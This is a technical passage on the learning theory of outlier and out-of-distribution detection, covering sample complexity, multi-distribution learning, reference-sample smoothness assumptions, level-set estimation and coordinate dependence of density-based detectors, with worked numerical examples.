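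A union bound shows how many examples this takes. Let the class contain H detectors. By Hoeffding's inequality, an error rate estimated from n examples is off by more than ε/2 with probability at most 2e^(−nε²/2). There are (k + 1)H error rates to estimate, so all the estimates are within ε/2 with probability at least 1 − δ if

n ≥ (2/ε²) ln(2(k + 1)H/δ).

The chosen detector's largest error is then at most ε above the smallest that any detector in the class achieves. With ten sources, 1,000 detectors and ε = δ = 0.05, this guarantee requires 10,396 examples from each distribution, or 114,356 in total. For a class of VC dimension d, the number of examples needed from each distribution is of order (d + ln((k + 1)/δ))/ε².

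If some detector in the class makes no errors on P or on any source, the learner can output any detector that makes none on its samples. A detector with an error rate above ε on one of the distributions passes that distribution's test with probability at most e^(−εn), so

n ≥ ln((k + 1)H/δ)/ε

is enough. In the same example, that is 247 per distribution and 2,717 in total.

A mixture's miss rate is the weighted average of its sources' miss rates, so these guarantees cover every mixture. If Q is not a mixture, but some mixture gives every region a probability within 0.02 of Q's, the miss rate on Q is at most 0.02 higher than on that mixture.

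In the case without errors, the learner comes close to the lowest risk at every value of π, so the outlier samples make detection learnable in the full sense. In other cases, the learner only brings its largest error close to the minimum possible. For the two overlapping intervals discussed earlier, that means accepting half of the overlap, which is far from optimal when outliers are rare. More samples from Q would not help, because they do not reveal π.

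### Choosing where to draw the next sample

Learning theorists call this problem multi-distribution learning. The learner can draw labeled examples from several distributions and must find a single rule whose largest error across them is close to the best possible. For detection, there are r = k + 1 distributions, with every example from P labeled "ordinary" and every example from the other k labeled "outlier".

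Drawing the same number of examples from every distribution is wasteful. Finding a good detector takes of order d/ε² examples, but checking one detector's error on one distribution takes only of order 1/ε², whatever the VC dimension d. A learner that can choose where to draw each example as it goes can concentrate on the distributions where its detector does badly. Nika Haghtalab, Michael Jordan and Eric Zhao showed in 2022 that, for a finite class, the number of distributions then adds to the total number of examples needed instead of multiplying it.

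For infinite classes of finite VC dimension, a gap remained between the upper and lower bounds on the number of samples needed. Awasthi, Haghtalab and Zhao (2023), in *Open Problem*, summarized the best known bounds and asked for the optimal number. Later that year, Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning*, matched the known lower bound up to logarithmic factors. Peng (2023), in *The sample complexity of multi-distribution learning*, came within a factor of it that grows more slowly than any fixed power of r/ε.

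The table shows the totals without constants and logarithmic factors, for ten outlier sources, d = 100 and ε = 0.05:

| Method or case | Order of the total | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate every detector's error on every distribution | dr/ε² | 440,000 |
| Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao | (d + r)/ε² + dr/ε | 66,400 |
| Awasthi and colleagues | d/ε⁴ + r/ε² | about 16 million |
| Zhang and colleagues | (d + r)/ε² | 44,400 |
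| Some detector in the class makes no errors | (d + r)/ε | 2,220 |

Awasthi and colleagues' bound looks poor here because ε is small and there are few sources. It improves on the bound in the previous row only when r exceeds about 1/ε³, which is 8,000 in this example.

All these methods treat learning as a game played over many rounds. The algorithm gives each distribution a weight and finds a detector with few errors on the weighted mixture. It then raises the weights of the distributions on which that detector does badly, and repeats. For each input, the final detector picks a round at random and uses that round's detector.

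In the earlier example with P in the middle and outliers on either side, three rules matter. "Accept numbers up to 7" misses all of Q₁, "accept numbers from 3" misses all of Q₂, and a rule that rejects everything raises a false alarm on every ordinary input. Every rule in the class has an error of 1 on at least one distribution. As the weights shift, the algorithm ends up using each of the three rules about equally often, so the random detector errs about a third of the time on each distribution. A majority vote of the three is always right, because two of them accept each ordinary input and two reject each outlier, but the vote is not itself a rule in the class.

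Peng explains that about log r rounds are enough when some detector in the class makes no errors. Otherwise the basic algorithm needs on the order of 1/ε² rounds, and drawing fresh samples for each would bring the total to (d + r)/ε⁴. To reduce this total, Zhang and colleagues reuse samples from one round to the next. Peng runs a coarser version of the algorithm inside each round, to avoid detectors that do very badly on any one distribution, and repeats this until few rounds are needed. Zhang and colleagues' algorithm is also easier to run, because it needs only a routine that finds the detector with the fewest errors on a weighted sample. The computing time of Peng's algorithm can grow exponentially even with such a routine.

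A random detector may accept a photograph and then reject the same photograph a minute later, which is a drawback in practice. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, some problems require at least on the order of dr/ε² examples if the detector must be deterministic and belong to the class. The simple method in the first row of the table is then about as good as any. But they prove this for distributions in which both labels may occur. In detection, every source has a single label, so fewer examples may be enough.

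The reduction in examples needed also depends on being able to go back for more. Someone with a fixed, downloaded collection of outliers cannot do this, and someone who commissions photographs may be able to do it only a few times. *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling* (2025) studies learners that must draw their examples in a limited number of rounds. In one of its proofs, a given distribution is hidden among k that are all generated in the same way. The learner cannot tell which one it is, so if it draws at most M examples in total, on average at most M/k of them come from that distribution.

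### What the learner gets from outlier samples

The learner needed outlier samples only when it didn't know the list. In both cases, it could succeed without knowing which source would appear in the test. So the samples mainly help the learner find out which outliers are possible, which is knowledge of the domain space.

Adding sources can therefore make detection worse. Suppose P is uniform on 0 to 10 and the test outliers are uniform on 12 to 15, so a cut-off at 11 is perfect. A developer adds a second source, uniform on 5 to 15, that never appears in the test. Between 5 and 10, this source and P have the same density, so every detector's false alarm rate and its miss rate on the second source add up to at least 0.5. A learner that minimizes the larger of these two rates will reject a quarter of ordinary inputs.

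Well-placed outliers can also reduce the number of ordinary examples needed. *ATOM* (2020) analyzes the case where P is a round, bell-shaped cloud in many dimensions and the detector accepts a ball around the cloud's estimated center. The detector must withstand small deliberate changes to its inputs, so it needs an accurate estimate of the center. With ordinary examples alone, the number needed for this is proportional to the dimension. If the learner also has plenty of outliers from a sphere around the cloud, it can shift the ball to exclude them and needs far fewer ordinary examples.

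The result assumes that the sampled outliers surround P. To see why this matters, let P be uniform on the interval from 0 to 10, and suppose the learner has 1,000 outliers drawn uniformly from 10 to 12. It can put its cut-off just below the smallest outlier, at about 10.002, without any ordinary examples. If the outliers came from 20 to 22 instead, the cut-off would be near 20, and the detector would accept everything between 10 and 20.

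### Sources that the learner has never sampled

When infinitely many outlier distributions are possible, the learner cannot sample them all. It can still learn to detect outliers if these distributions have enough in common. For example, if the outlier distribution Q always lies to the right of the ordinary distribution P, the learner needs only ordinary samples. But the outlier distributions may have nothing in common that a learner could use.

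In one family, inputs are whole numbers from 1 to a million, P is uniform on all but one of them, and Q always produces the missing number. This is a finite version of the one-point-removed families that Garov and Chaudhuri use. Every pair has a perfect detector, which rejects the missing number and accepts the rest. A sample from another pair's outlier distribution, such as 57, shows only that 57 is the outlier for that pair's P. Under the current pair's P, 57 is almost certainly an ordinary input.

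Samples of genuine outliers for the same P don't help either. Suppose P leaves out 101 numbers, chosen at random, each a separate outlier type. The learner receives 1,000 ordinary examples and samples from 100 of the types, and the test outlier is always the last one. With π = 0.2, rejecting an unseen number adds about 0.8 in a million to the learner's risk through false alarms. The number has about a one in a million chance of being the test outlier, so rejecting it lowers the expected risk from missed outliers by only about 0.2 in a million. The learner therefore does best to accept every unseen number, which gives a risk of 0.2, the same as without samples from the 100 outlier types.

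But with a single sample from the last type, the learner rejects all 101 numbers, accepts everything else and makes no errors, even if it has no ordinary examples. The number of outlier samples is therefore a poor measure of their value, since a learner with a million samples from only the first 100 types still misses every test outlier.

To rule out such cases without sampling every type, the learner needs an assumption that links the unseen types to something it can sample. The next section considers one such link, a reference distribution that gives enough probability to every region where outliers may be common.

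### Outlier types drawn at random

In the last example, an adversary made sure that the test outlier was the one type missing from training. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that theorists might obtain more positive results by averaging over the possible pairs instead of assuming the worst case. They could, for example, assume that the training types and the test type are independent draws from the same population of outlier types.

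Suppose P leaves out 1,000 numbers and each outlier draw is equally likely to give any of them. The learner rejects the outliers it has seen and accepts everything else. After k draws, the probability that a test outlier drawn the same way is new to the learner is 0.999^k, which falls to 5% after 2,995 draws. If an adversary chose the test outliers, it could always pick an unseen number, so the learner would miss every test outlier until it had seen all 1,000 numbers, which takes about 7,500 draws on average.

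If some types are rarer than others, the adversary's advantage grows without limit, since the rarest type may not appear in a billion draws. Rarity matters much less when the test type is drawn at random. The chance that a type with probability p is missing from k draws and then appears in the test is p(1 − p)^k, which is at most 1/(ek). With 1,000 types, the chance that the test type is new is therefore at most 1,000/(ek), which is below 5% after 7,358 draws, however rare some types are.

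A learner that generalizes from one outlier type to another can succeed with fewer draws than there are types. The miss rate averaged over the population of types equals the miss rate on a single combined distribution, which we sample by drawing a type and then an input of that type. Drawing k types independently and taking one input from each therefore gives k independent samples from this distribution. Detection then becomes the problem of telling two distributions apart, given samples from both.

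For a class of 1,000 detectors, one of which makes no errors on P or on the combined distribution, it takes

ln(2 × 1,000/0.05)/0.05 ≈ 212

ordinary examples and as many outlier types, with one input from each. With probability at least 0.95, the false alarm rate and the average miss rate are then both at most 5%. The population may contain millions of types, or infinitely many.

New types are more useful than more inputs from the same types. If a detector misses every input from 10% of types and catches every input from the rest, an estimate of its average miss rate from 50 types has a standard deviation of about 0.04, whether we have one input from each type or a thousand.

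In 2000, Jonathan Baxter analyzed two-level sampling, in which a learner draws several tasks from a common population and then some examples from each task. The learner looks for a hypothesis class that will suit new tasks from the same population, and it still receives examples of each new task. Detection is harder in this respect because the detector must handle a new outlier type without seeing any examples of it.

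An average miss rate of 5% may mean that the detector misses one outlier in twenty of every type, or that it misses every outlier from 5% of the types. For a hospital, the second case could mean that the detector never catches a particular rare disease. A developer can check for such failures by testing the detector on types kept out of training. If it catches nearly all the outliers from each of 59 randomly drawn held-out types, we can be 95% confident that it does so for at least 95% of the population of types, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05.

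The check is valid only for the population that supplied the 59 types. If a developer collects outliers from the web and then installs the detector in an emergency department, the training and test types come from different populations. A disease that first appears after the developer stops collecting could not have been sampled.

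## Can a broad reference sample stand in for outliers never seen?

A learner can do without samples from the test outliers if it has samples from a distribution that gives enough probability to every region where those outliers may fall. Let A be the distribution of the auxiliary outliers, and suppose that for some number M,

Q(S) ≤ M × A(S) for every region S.

Now let S be the region that a detector accepts. Its probability under Q is the miss rate on Q, and its probability under A is the miss rate on A, so

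miss rate on Q ≤ M × miss rate on A.

If M = 20, a detector that misses 0.5% of the auxiliary outliers misses at most 10% of the test outliers.

For example, let P be uniform on −10 to 0 and A uniform on 0 to 100. M = 20 then covers every Q on 0 to 100 with density at most 0.2, including the uniform distribution on any interval of length 5 in that range. The learner doesn't need to know which of these infinitely many distributions it will face. A detector whose only error is accepting the numbers from 50 to 50.5 misses 0.5% of A and 10% of a Q that is uniform on 48 to 53. The second rate is exactly 20 times the first, so the bound is tight in this example.

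The guarantee requires more outlier samples. To bring the miss rate on Q below 5%, the learner must bring the miss rate on A below 5%/M. In the earlier example, 212 outliers were enough for a class of 1,000 detectors. With M = 20, the learner needs 4,239. The number of ordinary examples doesn't change.

M can be very large in high dimensions. If A is uniform on a cube and Q is uniform on a cube inside it with sides half as long, M is 2 in one dimension, 1,024 in ten and about 10³⁰ in a hundred. In ten dimensions, guaranteeing a miss rate of at most 5% on Q requires a miss rate on A below 0.005%.

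### Regions that the auxiliary outliers never reach

If Q gives positive probability to a region where A gives none, no M satisfies the condition. In the example, suppose Q is uniform on −20 to −10. The rule "accept numbers up to 0" makes no errors on P or A but misses every outlier from Q.

If a small part of Q falls outside the condition, it adds at most its own probability to the bound on the miss rate. Suppose 3% of Q's probability lies in regions that A never reaches and the bound with M = 20 holds everywhere else. A miss rate of 0.5% on A then guarantees a miss rate of at most 20 × 0.5% + 3% = 13% on Q.

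A limited hypothesis class can also extend the guarantee to outliers that A never produces. Mansouri and Ben-David (2025), in *Learning from positive and unlabeled examples*, study ordinary training examples that come from a shifted distribution, measuring the shift by the inverse of M. They require a bound only for regions where two detectors in the class can disagree. The same restriction works for outliers. Suppose the class contains only rules of the form "accept numbers up to t", and Q always produces 500. A rule that accepts 500 also accepts everything from 0 to 100, so it misses all of A. M = 1 is therefore enough, although A never produces a number near 500. But this requires the class to be right about the shape of the ordinary region, and it doesn't help with outliers at −15.

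*Tight Rates in Supervised Outlier Transfer Learning* (Kalan and Kpotufe, 2023) shows that, under the Neyman–Pearson criterion, imperfect outliers can be enough if they lead to the same best detector as the test outliers. But the excess miss rate after n imperfect outliers may shrink only as n^(−1/(2ρ)), where ρ measures how poorly these outliers reveal that detector's boundary. At that rate, halving the excess takes 4 times as many samples when ρ = 1 and 64 times as many when ρ = 3.

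### Reference samples without labels

So far, every sample from A has been a known outlier. In their smoothed analysis of learning from positive samples, Lee and colleagues show that a learner can also use a reference sample that includes unmarked ordinary inputs, provided the learner's class contains a perfect detector.

Let R be the reference distribution, and let T be the distribution of all test inputs, a share 1 − π from P and a share π from Q. The smoothness assumption is that, for known constants σ between 0 and 1 and q ≥ 1,

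T(S) ≤ (1/σ) × R(S)^(1/q) for every region S.

When q = 1, this is the earlier condition with M = 1/σ, applied to T and R. For example, it holds with σ = 1/2 if half of the reference inputs come from T and the other half come from anywhere.

A larger q allows T to put more probability where R has little. Suppose R is uniform on 0 to 1 and T has density 1/(2√x) on the same interval. The ratio of T's density to R's grows without limit near zero, so no constant M bounds it. But a region of length s has probability at most √s under T, so the assumption holds with σ = 1 and q = 2. A region with 0.01% of R's probability can have up to 1% of T's.

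Under this assumption, every class of finite VC dimension d becomes learnable. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the learner needs

(d + log(1/δ))/(εσ)^(2q)

samples from P and as many from R. For half-planes (d = 3) with σ = 1/2 and ε = δ = 0.05, the expression gives about 9,600 for q = 1 and 15 million for q = 2. Supervised learning with a perfect half-plane needs about 120 by the same kind of count.

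The assumption works by ruling out the pairs that made half-planes unlearnable from ordinary samples alone. In those pairs, the outlier could be any one of a million points on a circle. If π = 0.2, T gives the outlier a probability of 0.2, so with σ = 1/2 and q = 1 the reference distribution must give that point a probability of at least 0.1. At most ten points can have that much probability, and a modest reference sample will contain all of them.

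For q = 1, nobody knows whether the sample size has to grow as 1/ε² or only as 1/ε. Lee and colleagues reach 1/ε by also assuming that T(S) ≥ σR(S) for every region S, which means the reference can't contain anything that the test does not. Web collections are likely to violate this assumption.

### Why ordinary training fails

One obvious method is to label every reference sample "outlier" and choose the detector that makes the fewest errors. This is empirical risk minimization, the standard method of supervised learning, except that some of the labels are wrong.

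Suppose P puts 90% of its probability evenly between 0 and 1 and the other 10% evenly between 1 and 10. Outliers lie between 10 and 20, the reference distribution R is uniform on 0 to 20, and the class contains the rules "accept numbers up to t". The cut-off at 10 separates P from the outliers perfectly, but it accepts half of R, which counts as an error rate of 0.5. A cut-off at 1 rejects 10% of P and accepts 5% of R, for a total of 0.15. The learner therefore chooses the cut-off at 1, and more data make that choice more likely.

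The mistake comes from rejecting some ordinary examples, whose labels are right, in order to reject more reference samples, whose labels may be wrong. Practitioners who learn from positive and unlabeled data often avoid this by considering only detectors that accept every ordinary example and choosing the one that accepts the fewest unlabeled samples. Lee and colleagues call this pessimistic empirical risk minimization. In the example, it puts the cut-off at the largest ordinary number in the sample, which approaches 10 as the sample grows.

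If the reference distribution is the test distribution, choosing once in this way is enough, as Mansouri and Ben-David confirm with a new proof of a 2002 result. This can fail when the reference is broader. For example, four unit squares lie in a row. Ordinary inputs are uniform on the middle two, and the outliers are uniform either on the leftmost square or on the rightmost one. The reference puts 35% of its probability on the leftmost square, 40% on the middle two and 25% on the rightmost. With π = 0.2, the smoothness assumption holds in both cases with σ = 1/2 and q = 1.

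A half-plane that contains the middle squares cannot leave out parts of both end squares. So the pessimistic choice is the half-plane that leaves out the left square, because more reference samples lie there. If the test outliers are on the right, this half-plane misses all of them.

### Repeating the pessimistic choice

Lee and colleagues solve this by making the choice many times:

1. Among the half-planes that contain every ordinary example, choose the one that contains the fewest reference samples.
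2. Delete the reference samples that it leaves out.
3. Repeat both steps with the remaining reference samples, for 1/(σε)^q rounds in total.
4. Accept a new input only if every chosen half-plane contains it.

In the row of squares, the first round removes the left square and the second removes the right one. Later rounds can only trim thin strips at the edges of the middle squares, beyond the outermost ordinary examples. The final detector accepts almost exactly the middle squares, so it works wherever the outliers are.

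With σ = 1/2, ε = 0.05 and q = 1, there are 40 rounds. Each round deletes at most as many reference samples as the round before, because a half-plane that could delete more would have been a better choice earlier. Each sample can be deleted only once, so the last round deletes at most 1/40 of the reference samples, or 2.5%.

The perfect half-plane contains every ordinary example, so it was available in the last round and could not have deleted more than 2.5% of the reference samples either. Outliers that the final detector still accepts therefore make up at most 2.5% of the reference samples. If we ignore sampling error, the smoothness assumption implies that such outliers make up at most 2 × 2.5% = 5% of the test inputs.

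That 5% is a share of all test inputs, so with π = 0.2 it would allow a miss rate of 25%. To guarantee a miss rate of 5%, we would have to set ε to 0.01, which would take 200 rounds and about 25 times as many samples.

Each round may also reject some ordinary inputs, and these losses add up. The formula has 2q in its exponent so that the sample is large enough to limit the loss in each round to about (σε)^(2q). In the example, that is 1/1,600 per round, or at most 2.5% over 40 rounds.

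In the plane, a computer can easily find the best half-plane in each round by trying the lines through pairs of sample points, but the equivalent search may be very slow in many dimensions. Lee and colleagues give a faster version that replaces each search with a regression on polynomials. It requires a known lower bound on the share of ordinary test inputs, and polynomials that approximate the class well under R. For half-spaces and bell-shaped distributions, the known bound on the polynomials' degree is of order 1/ζ⁴, where ζ is the approximation error. For an error of 0.1, this bound is on the order of 10,000, so the faster version is far from practical.

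### Why the detector must leave the class

The final detector is an intersection of half-planes, which is usually not a half-plane, and this is unavoidable. In the row of squares, the ordinary examples and the reference samples look the same whether the outliers are on the left or on the right. A different half-plane is perfect in each case, and the samples give no way to choose between them.

Suppose the learner must output a half-plane. Any half-plane that contains the middle squares also contains at least one of the end squares, and any that excludes both end squares also excludes the ordinary inputs. For every half-plane, the risks in the two cases add up to at least 0.2. The learner's average risk is therefore at least 0.1 in one of the cases, even if it chooses at random and has unlimited data. A vertical band around the middle squares has zero risk in both cases.

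This example adapts a one-dimensional one from Lee and colleagues. They also draw a case in which the true boundary is a single line, but the data would look the same if it were a hexagon. The learner has to reject points beyond all six sides, although five of those sides may border regions where no test points fall.

Without a reference sample, Garov and Chaudhuri's procedure would accept only the convex hull of the ordinary examples. The learner uses the reference sample to decide where a boundary is useful. It doesn't have to draw boundaries in other directions, so it can accept ordinary inputs there that it hasn't seen.

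Unless a class can be learned from ordinary examples alone, some reference samples are necessary, even with unlimited ordinary examples. Mansouri and Ben-David prove this using the claw number of a class, which is the largest h such that, for every size above h, there is a set of that many points from which the class can leave out any h and contain the rest. The claw number is zero exactly when the class is learnable from ordinary examples alone. Half-planes have claw number 1, since they can leave out any single point on a circle but not any two. A class with claw number h ≥ 1 needs on the order of (h + ln(1/δ))/ε unlabeled samples, even if these come from the test distribution itself. For half-planes with ε = δ = 0.05, that is about 80, up to a constant factor.

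### Several references, only one of them adequate

Suppose a developer has ten collections of photographs and believes that one of them covers the possible outliers, but doesn't know which. Lee and colleagues show that this is enough to learn out-of-distribution detection.

The simplest approach is to draw from all ten equally. Each collection makes up a tenth of the mixture, so for q = 1 the mixture satisfies the smoothness assumption with σ a tenth as large. The formula gives a sample size 100 times as large. The factor is also 100 for larger q, because the larger exponent offsets the smaller reduction in σ.

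But the polynomials the faster algorithm needs may exist for the adequate reference and not for the mixture. Lee and colleagues therefore run the algorithm on each reference separately and test each resulting detector on fresh ordinary examples. They discard any detector that raises too many false alarms and accept an input only if every remaining detector accepts it.

The detector from the adequate reference passes this test, and it rejects nearly all the outliers that the test will contain. Adding detectors from bad references to the intersection can't make it accept more outliers, but can add false alarms, which the learner can measure. If each of the ten detectors rejects at most 0.5% of ordinary inputs, the intersection rejects at most 5%.

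Lists of this kind can also come from a single unreliable source. Suppose the test distribution is a bell curve in several dimensions, and only a fraction γ of the source's samples come from it, while an adversary chooses the rest. Existing methods can turn these samples into a list of at most 2/γ candidate distributions, at least one of which is close enough to the test distribution to serve as a reference. If the adversary chooses 99% of the samples, the list has at most 200 candidates.

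### Can the assumption be checked?

The learner cannot confirm the smoothness assumption from ordinary examples and reference samples, because the assumption depends on Q. Suppose the outliers in the row of squares lie above the middle squares, where the reference has no probability. The training data don't change, so the learner again accepts a vertical band, which now contains every outlier.

Lee and colleagues treat σ and q as known. They describe a test for whether suitable polynomials exist under R, but this test concerns the faster algorithm and does not check whether R covers the outliers.

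An unlabeled batch of test inputs can reveal some violations. If 10% of the batch falls in a region that contains none of 10,000 reference samples, σ = 1/2 with q = 1 is not credible. Passing this check is weaker evidence than failing it. If R is uniform on an interval and T is uniform on a million points scattered through it, then T puts all its probability on points to which R gives none. Yet samples from T look uniform on the interval until a number repeats, which typically takes more than 1,000 draws. A learner with a large enough batch could instead use the batch itself as the reference, with σ = q = 1.

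The assumption is easier to defend when we know how the data were collected. Lee and colleagues mention the search for genes that cause disease, where the unlabeled sample may cover all known genes and the test sample only the relevant ones. If the reference sample is uniform over 20,000 genes and the test sample is uniform over 1,000 of them, then σ = 1/20 and q = 1, whichever 1,000 they are. There is no comparable list of photographs to draw from.

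A developer who is unsure of σ can choose a smaller value, since that only weakens the assumption. Each halving of σ quadruples the required sample size when q = 1 and multiplies it by 16 when q = 2. A still weaker assumption bounds only the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average under T of the logarithm of the density ratio between T and R. Learning is still possible in principle. But with a bound of 1 on the divergence, Lee and colleagues' guarantee keeps wrongly accepted test inputs below 5% only if the detector's error region has a probability under R of less than about 10⁻²⁶, and no reference sample is large enough to establish that.

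## What does a classifier learn when ordinary data are set against a background distribution?

In the last section's example, a learner labeled every reference sample "outlier" and chose the cut-off with the fewest errors, which was 1, although ordinary inputs continued to 10. The same procedure gives the right answer if the goal is to find where ordinary inputs are concentrated. Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005), in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*, prove this and show how the learner should weight the two kinds of error.

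### Level sets of a density

Let P be the distribution of ordinary inputs and μ a background distribution that the learner knows or can sample. Let h be the density of P relative to μ, so h(x) = 3 means that inputs near x are three times as common under P as under μ. If μ is uniform between 0 and 1, h is the usual density of P. For a chosen threshold ρ > 0, the detector should accept inputs in the level set {h > ρ} and reject all others, on the assumption that anomalies occur where ordinary inputs are sparse relative to the background.

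To find the level set, the learner trains a classifier to distinguish samples of P from samples of μ. It gives weight 1/(1 + ρ) to errors on P and weight ρ/(1 + ρ) to errors on μ. The classifier's risk is then

R = (false alarm rate + ρ × volume) / (1 + ρ),

where the volume is the probability that μ assigns to the accepted region.

A small region around x with probability m under μ has probability about h(x)m under P. Rejecting the region adds h(x)m/(1 + ρ) to the risk, and accepting it adds ρm/(1 + ρ). Accepting adds less risk exactly when h(x) > ρ, so the classifier with the lowest risk accepts the level set {h > ρ}.

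In the last section's example, h is 18 between 0 and 1, 2/9 between 1 and 10, and zero above 10. Counting all errors equally corresponds to ρ = 1, so the learner put its cut-off at 1. With any ρ below 2/9 (a weight above 9/11 on P), it would have put the cut-off at 10. The samples don't show which threshold is right, because that depends on where the outliers are.

R is the risk used throughout this report, with μ in place of Q and π = ρ/(1 + ρ). The level set is therefore the best possible detector if the test outliers follow the background distribution and make up a fraction π of the test data. For other outliers, it may be far from the best.

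Researchers can measure R without outliers, using fresh samples from P and μ. Steinwart and colleagues used it to compare detectors on 16 months of network traffic from one computer, summarized each hour by 12 features. They trained a support vector machine, a standard type of classifier, to separate this traffic from uniform background samples. At nearly all values of ρ, this classifier had a much lower R than a single fitted bell curve or a one-class support vector machine, which uses no background samples. A mixture of bell curves did about as well as the classifier. The comparison involved no known intrusions, so it shows how tightly each detector enclosed the ordinary traffic, not how many attacks each would catch.

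### A triangular density

Suppose μ is uniform between 0 and 1, P has density h(x) = 2x there, and ρ = 0.5. The level set is then the interval above 0.25, and the weights are 2/3 on P and 1/3 on μ.

A detector that accepts numbers above t has a false alarm rate of t² and a volume of 1 − t, so its risk is

R = (2/3)t² + (1/3)(1 − t).

R is lowest at t = 0.25, as expected, where it is about 0.29. The false alarm rate there is 0.25², or 6.25%. An R of 0.29 would be poor for an ordinary classifier, but most of it comes from the 75% of background samples that fall in the accepted region, which the classifier correctly accepts.

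### How classification error limits level-set error

A classifier trained on a finite sample will have a risk somewhat above the lowest. Let e be this excess, and let E be the region where the detector disagrees with the level set. By the cost comparison above, a mistake at x costs |h(x) − ρ|/(1 + ρ) per unit of background probability, so

e = (1/(1 + ρ)) × ∫ |h(x) − ρ| dμ(x), taken over E.

The level-set error is μ(E), the background probability of E. Nobody can measure it directly, because the true level set is unknown. A small e doesn't guarantee a small level-set error, since mistakes cost almost nothing where h is close to ρ. A noise condition limits how much of the background lies there. It requires constants C and q > 0 such that, for all small t,

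μ(|h − ρ| ≤ t) ≤ C × t^q.

A large q means that h spends little of the background near the threshold.

To bound the level-set error, split E into two parts. The part where h is within t of ρ has background probability at most Ct^q. In the rest of E, each unit of background probability costs more than t/(1 + ρ), so this part has probability at most (1 + ρ)e/t. Adding the two and choosing t to balance them gives

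level-set error ≤ c × e^(q/(1+q)),

where c is a constant that depends on C, q and ρ.

For the triangular density, h is within t of 0.5 on an interval of length t, so C = q = 1 and the bound is 2√(1.5e). If the excess is 0.0001, the level-set error is at most 0.025. Reducing the excess by a factor of 100 reduces this bound by a factor of 10.

Steinwart and colleagues also prove that their support vector machine is consistent, meaning that its risk approaches the lowest possible and its level-set error approaches zero as the numbers of ordinary and background samples grow together. This holds for every P that has a density relative to μ, if inputs come from a closed and bounded region, the machine can approximate every continuous function, and its penalty on complicated solutions shrinks slowly enough. The result doesn't require the noise condition, which matters only for how e translates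 into level-set error.

### Outliers inside the level set

A consistent detector approaches the level set, but it may still miss every outlier. Suppose the density is the triangular one, ρ = 0.5, and the outliers are uniform between 0.25 and 0.5. The detector accepts all of them, even with unlimited data. If π = 0.2, its risk on the actual test is 0.8 × 0.0625 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.25, which is worse than the 0.2 it would get by accepting everything. A detector that rejected only the numbers between 0.25 and 0.5 would have a risk of 0.15.

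With M = 4 and a volume of 0.75, the bounded-ratio guarantee from the last section only limits the miss rate to 300%, so it is no help. Raising ρ to 1 moves the cut-off to 0.5, which catches all these outliers but raises the false alarm rate to 25%.

Steinwart and colleagues give a similar warning about tasks such as intrusion detection, where each input has a true label that the learner never sees. A detector can come very close to the lowest R and still separate intrusions from normal traffic poorly, because the choice of μ and ρ determines what counts as an anomaly, and in such tasks the developer has to guess both. They therefore object to the common practice of judging anomaly detectors by their accuracy on labeled benchmarks, since a detector that found the level set almost perfectly may still score badly if μ and ρ don't suit the benchmark.

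### Defending against an adversary

One argument for level sets is that they limit the harm an adversary can do. El-Yaniv and Nisenson (2010) treat detection as a game in *On the Foundations of Adversarial Single-Class Classification*. The learner chooses a probability of rejecting each input, subject to a limit on the false alarm rate. An adversary then chooses Q to maximize the miss rate. They first assume that the learner knows P exactly, so that any difficulty comes from the adversary, not from a lack of data.

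The best detector depends on which distributions Q the adversary can choose. Suppose the density of Q relative to μ cannot exceed M. If the detector accepts a region of volume v, the adversary can put at most Mv of Q's probability there, so the worst miss rate is Mv or 1, whichever is smaller. A learner that doesn't randomize should therefore accept the region of smallest volume that meets the false alarm limit. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, with μ in place of Q, that region is a level set of the ordinary data's density relative to μ.

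For the triangular density and a limit of 6.25%, the smallest possible volume of the accepted region is 0.75. If M = 1.2, the worst miss rate is 90%. If M is 4/3 or more, the adversary can fit all of Q inside the accepted region, so the level set gives no protection.

If a detector doesn't randomize, an unrestricted adversary can always produce an input that it accepts, so its worst miss rate is 100%. A detector that ignores its input and rejects 5% of the time at random has a false alarm rate of 5% and a miss rate of 95% for every Q. No detector with a false alarm rate of at most 5% has a lower worst miss rate. If it rejected every input with probability above 5%, its false alarm rate would also be above 5%, so it must reject some input with probability at most 5%, and the adversary can always produce that input. El-Yaniv and Nisenson found that random rejection can be a significant advantage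 in other versions of the game.

For learners that don't randomize, detection can be reduced to classification against an artificially generated second class. The resulting algorithm rejects the regions where P has low density, and it is provably consistent.

### The choice of coordinates

Many detectors use the ordinary density of P, which amounts to choosing a uniform background. But a distribution that is uniform in one set of coordinates may not be uniform in another. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2021) shows how much a detector's results can depend on the choice of coordinates.

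When a function f re-expresses each input x as z = f(x), the density at z is the density at x divided by the rate at which f stretches the space there. Suppose we record the square of each number from the triangular density. Since P gives probability x² to the numbers below x, the squares are uniform between 0 and 1. Their density is the same everywhere, so it gives no reason to reject one input before another. If we record fourth powers instead, the ranking reverses:

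| Recorded value | Density of ordinary inputs | Inputs rejected at a false alarm rate of 6.25% |
|---|---|---|
| z = x | 2z, rising | x below 0.25 |
| z = x² | 1, constant | no basis for choosing |
| z = x⁴ | 1/(2√z), falling | x above 0.968 |

All three versions carry the same information. Le Lan and Dinh argue that, with unlimited data, a detector's decisions should not change under any continuous and invertible change of coordinates, just as a photograph of a dog shows a dog in any file format. The decisions of density-based detectors can change. If ordinary inputs have a positive density on a convex region of any dimension, replacing each coordinate with its cumulative probability, given the coordinates before it, makes their distribution uniform. Le Lan and Dinh also construct coordinates in which the density follows any chosen ranking of the inputs.

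Their argument assumes that the density is known exactly, so it does not depend on the errors in fitted models that Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath blamed for the failures of image generators.

The relative density h avoids the problem if the background samples are converted along with the data. A background that is uniform in x has density 1/(2√z) in the coordinate z = x². The ordinary data have constant density in z, and dividing that by the background density gives 2√z, or 2x, as before. The decisions change only if the developer draws a new background that is uniform in z. Choosing the coordinate in which the background is uniform therefore means choosing μ, and a uniform background is no more neutral than any other. Le Lan and Dinh recommend that developers state their assumptions about anomalies.

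### Uniform samples in many dimensions

Even if the developer wants a uniform background, it is hard to learn from in many dimensions because almost none of its samples fall near the ordinary inputs. Suppose the background is uniform on the unit cube, P is uniform on a cube with sides of 0.5 at its center, and a detector mistakenly accepts a centered cube with sides of 0.9. In two dimensions, the larger cube holds 81% of the background samples and the smaller one 25%, so the mistake is obvious. In 100 dimensions, the larger cube holds only about one background sample in 38,000. With 10,000 samples, there is a 77% chance that none falls inside it.

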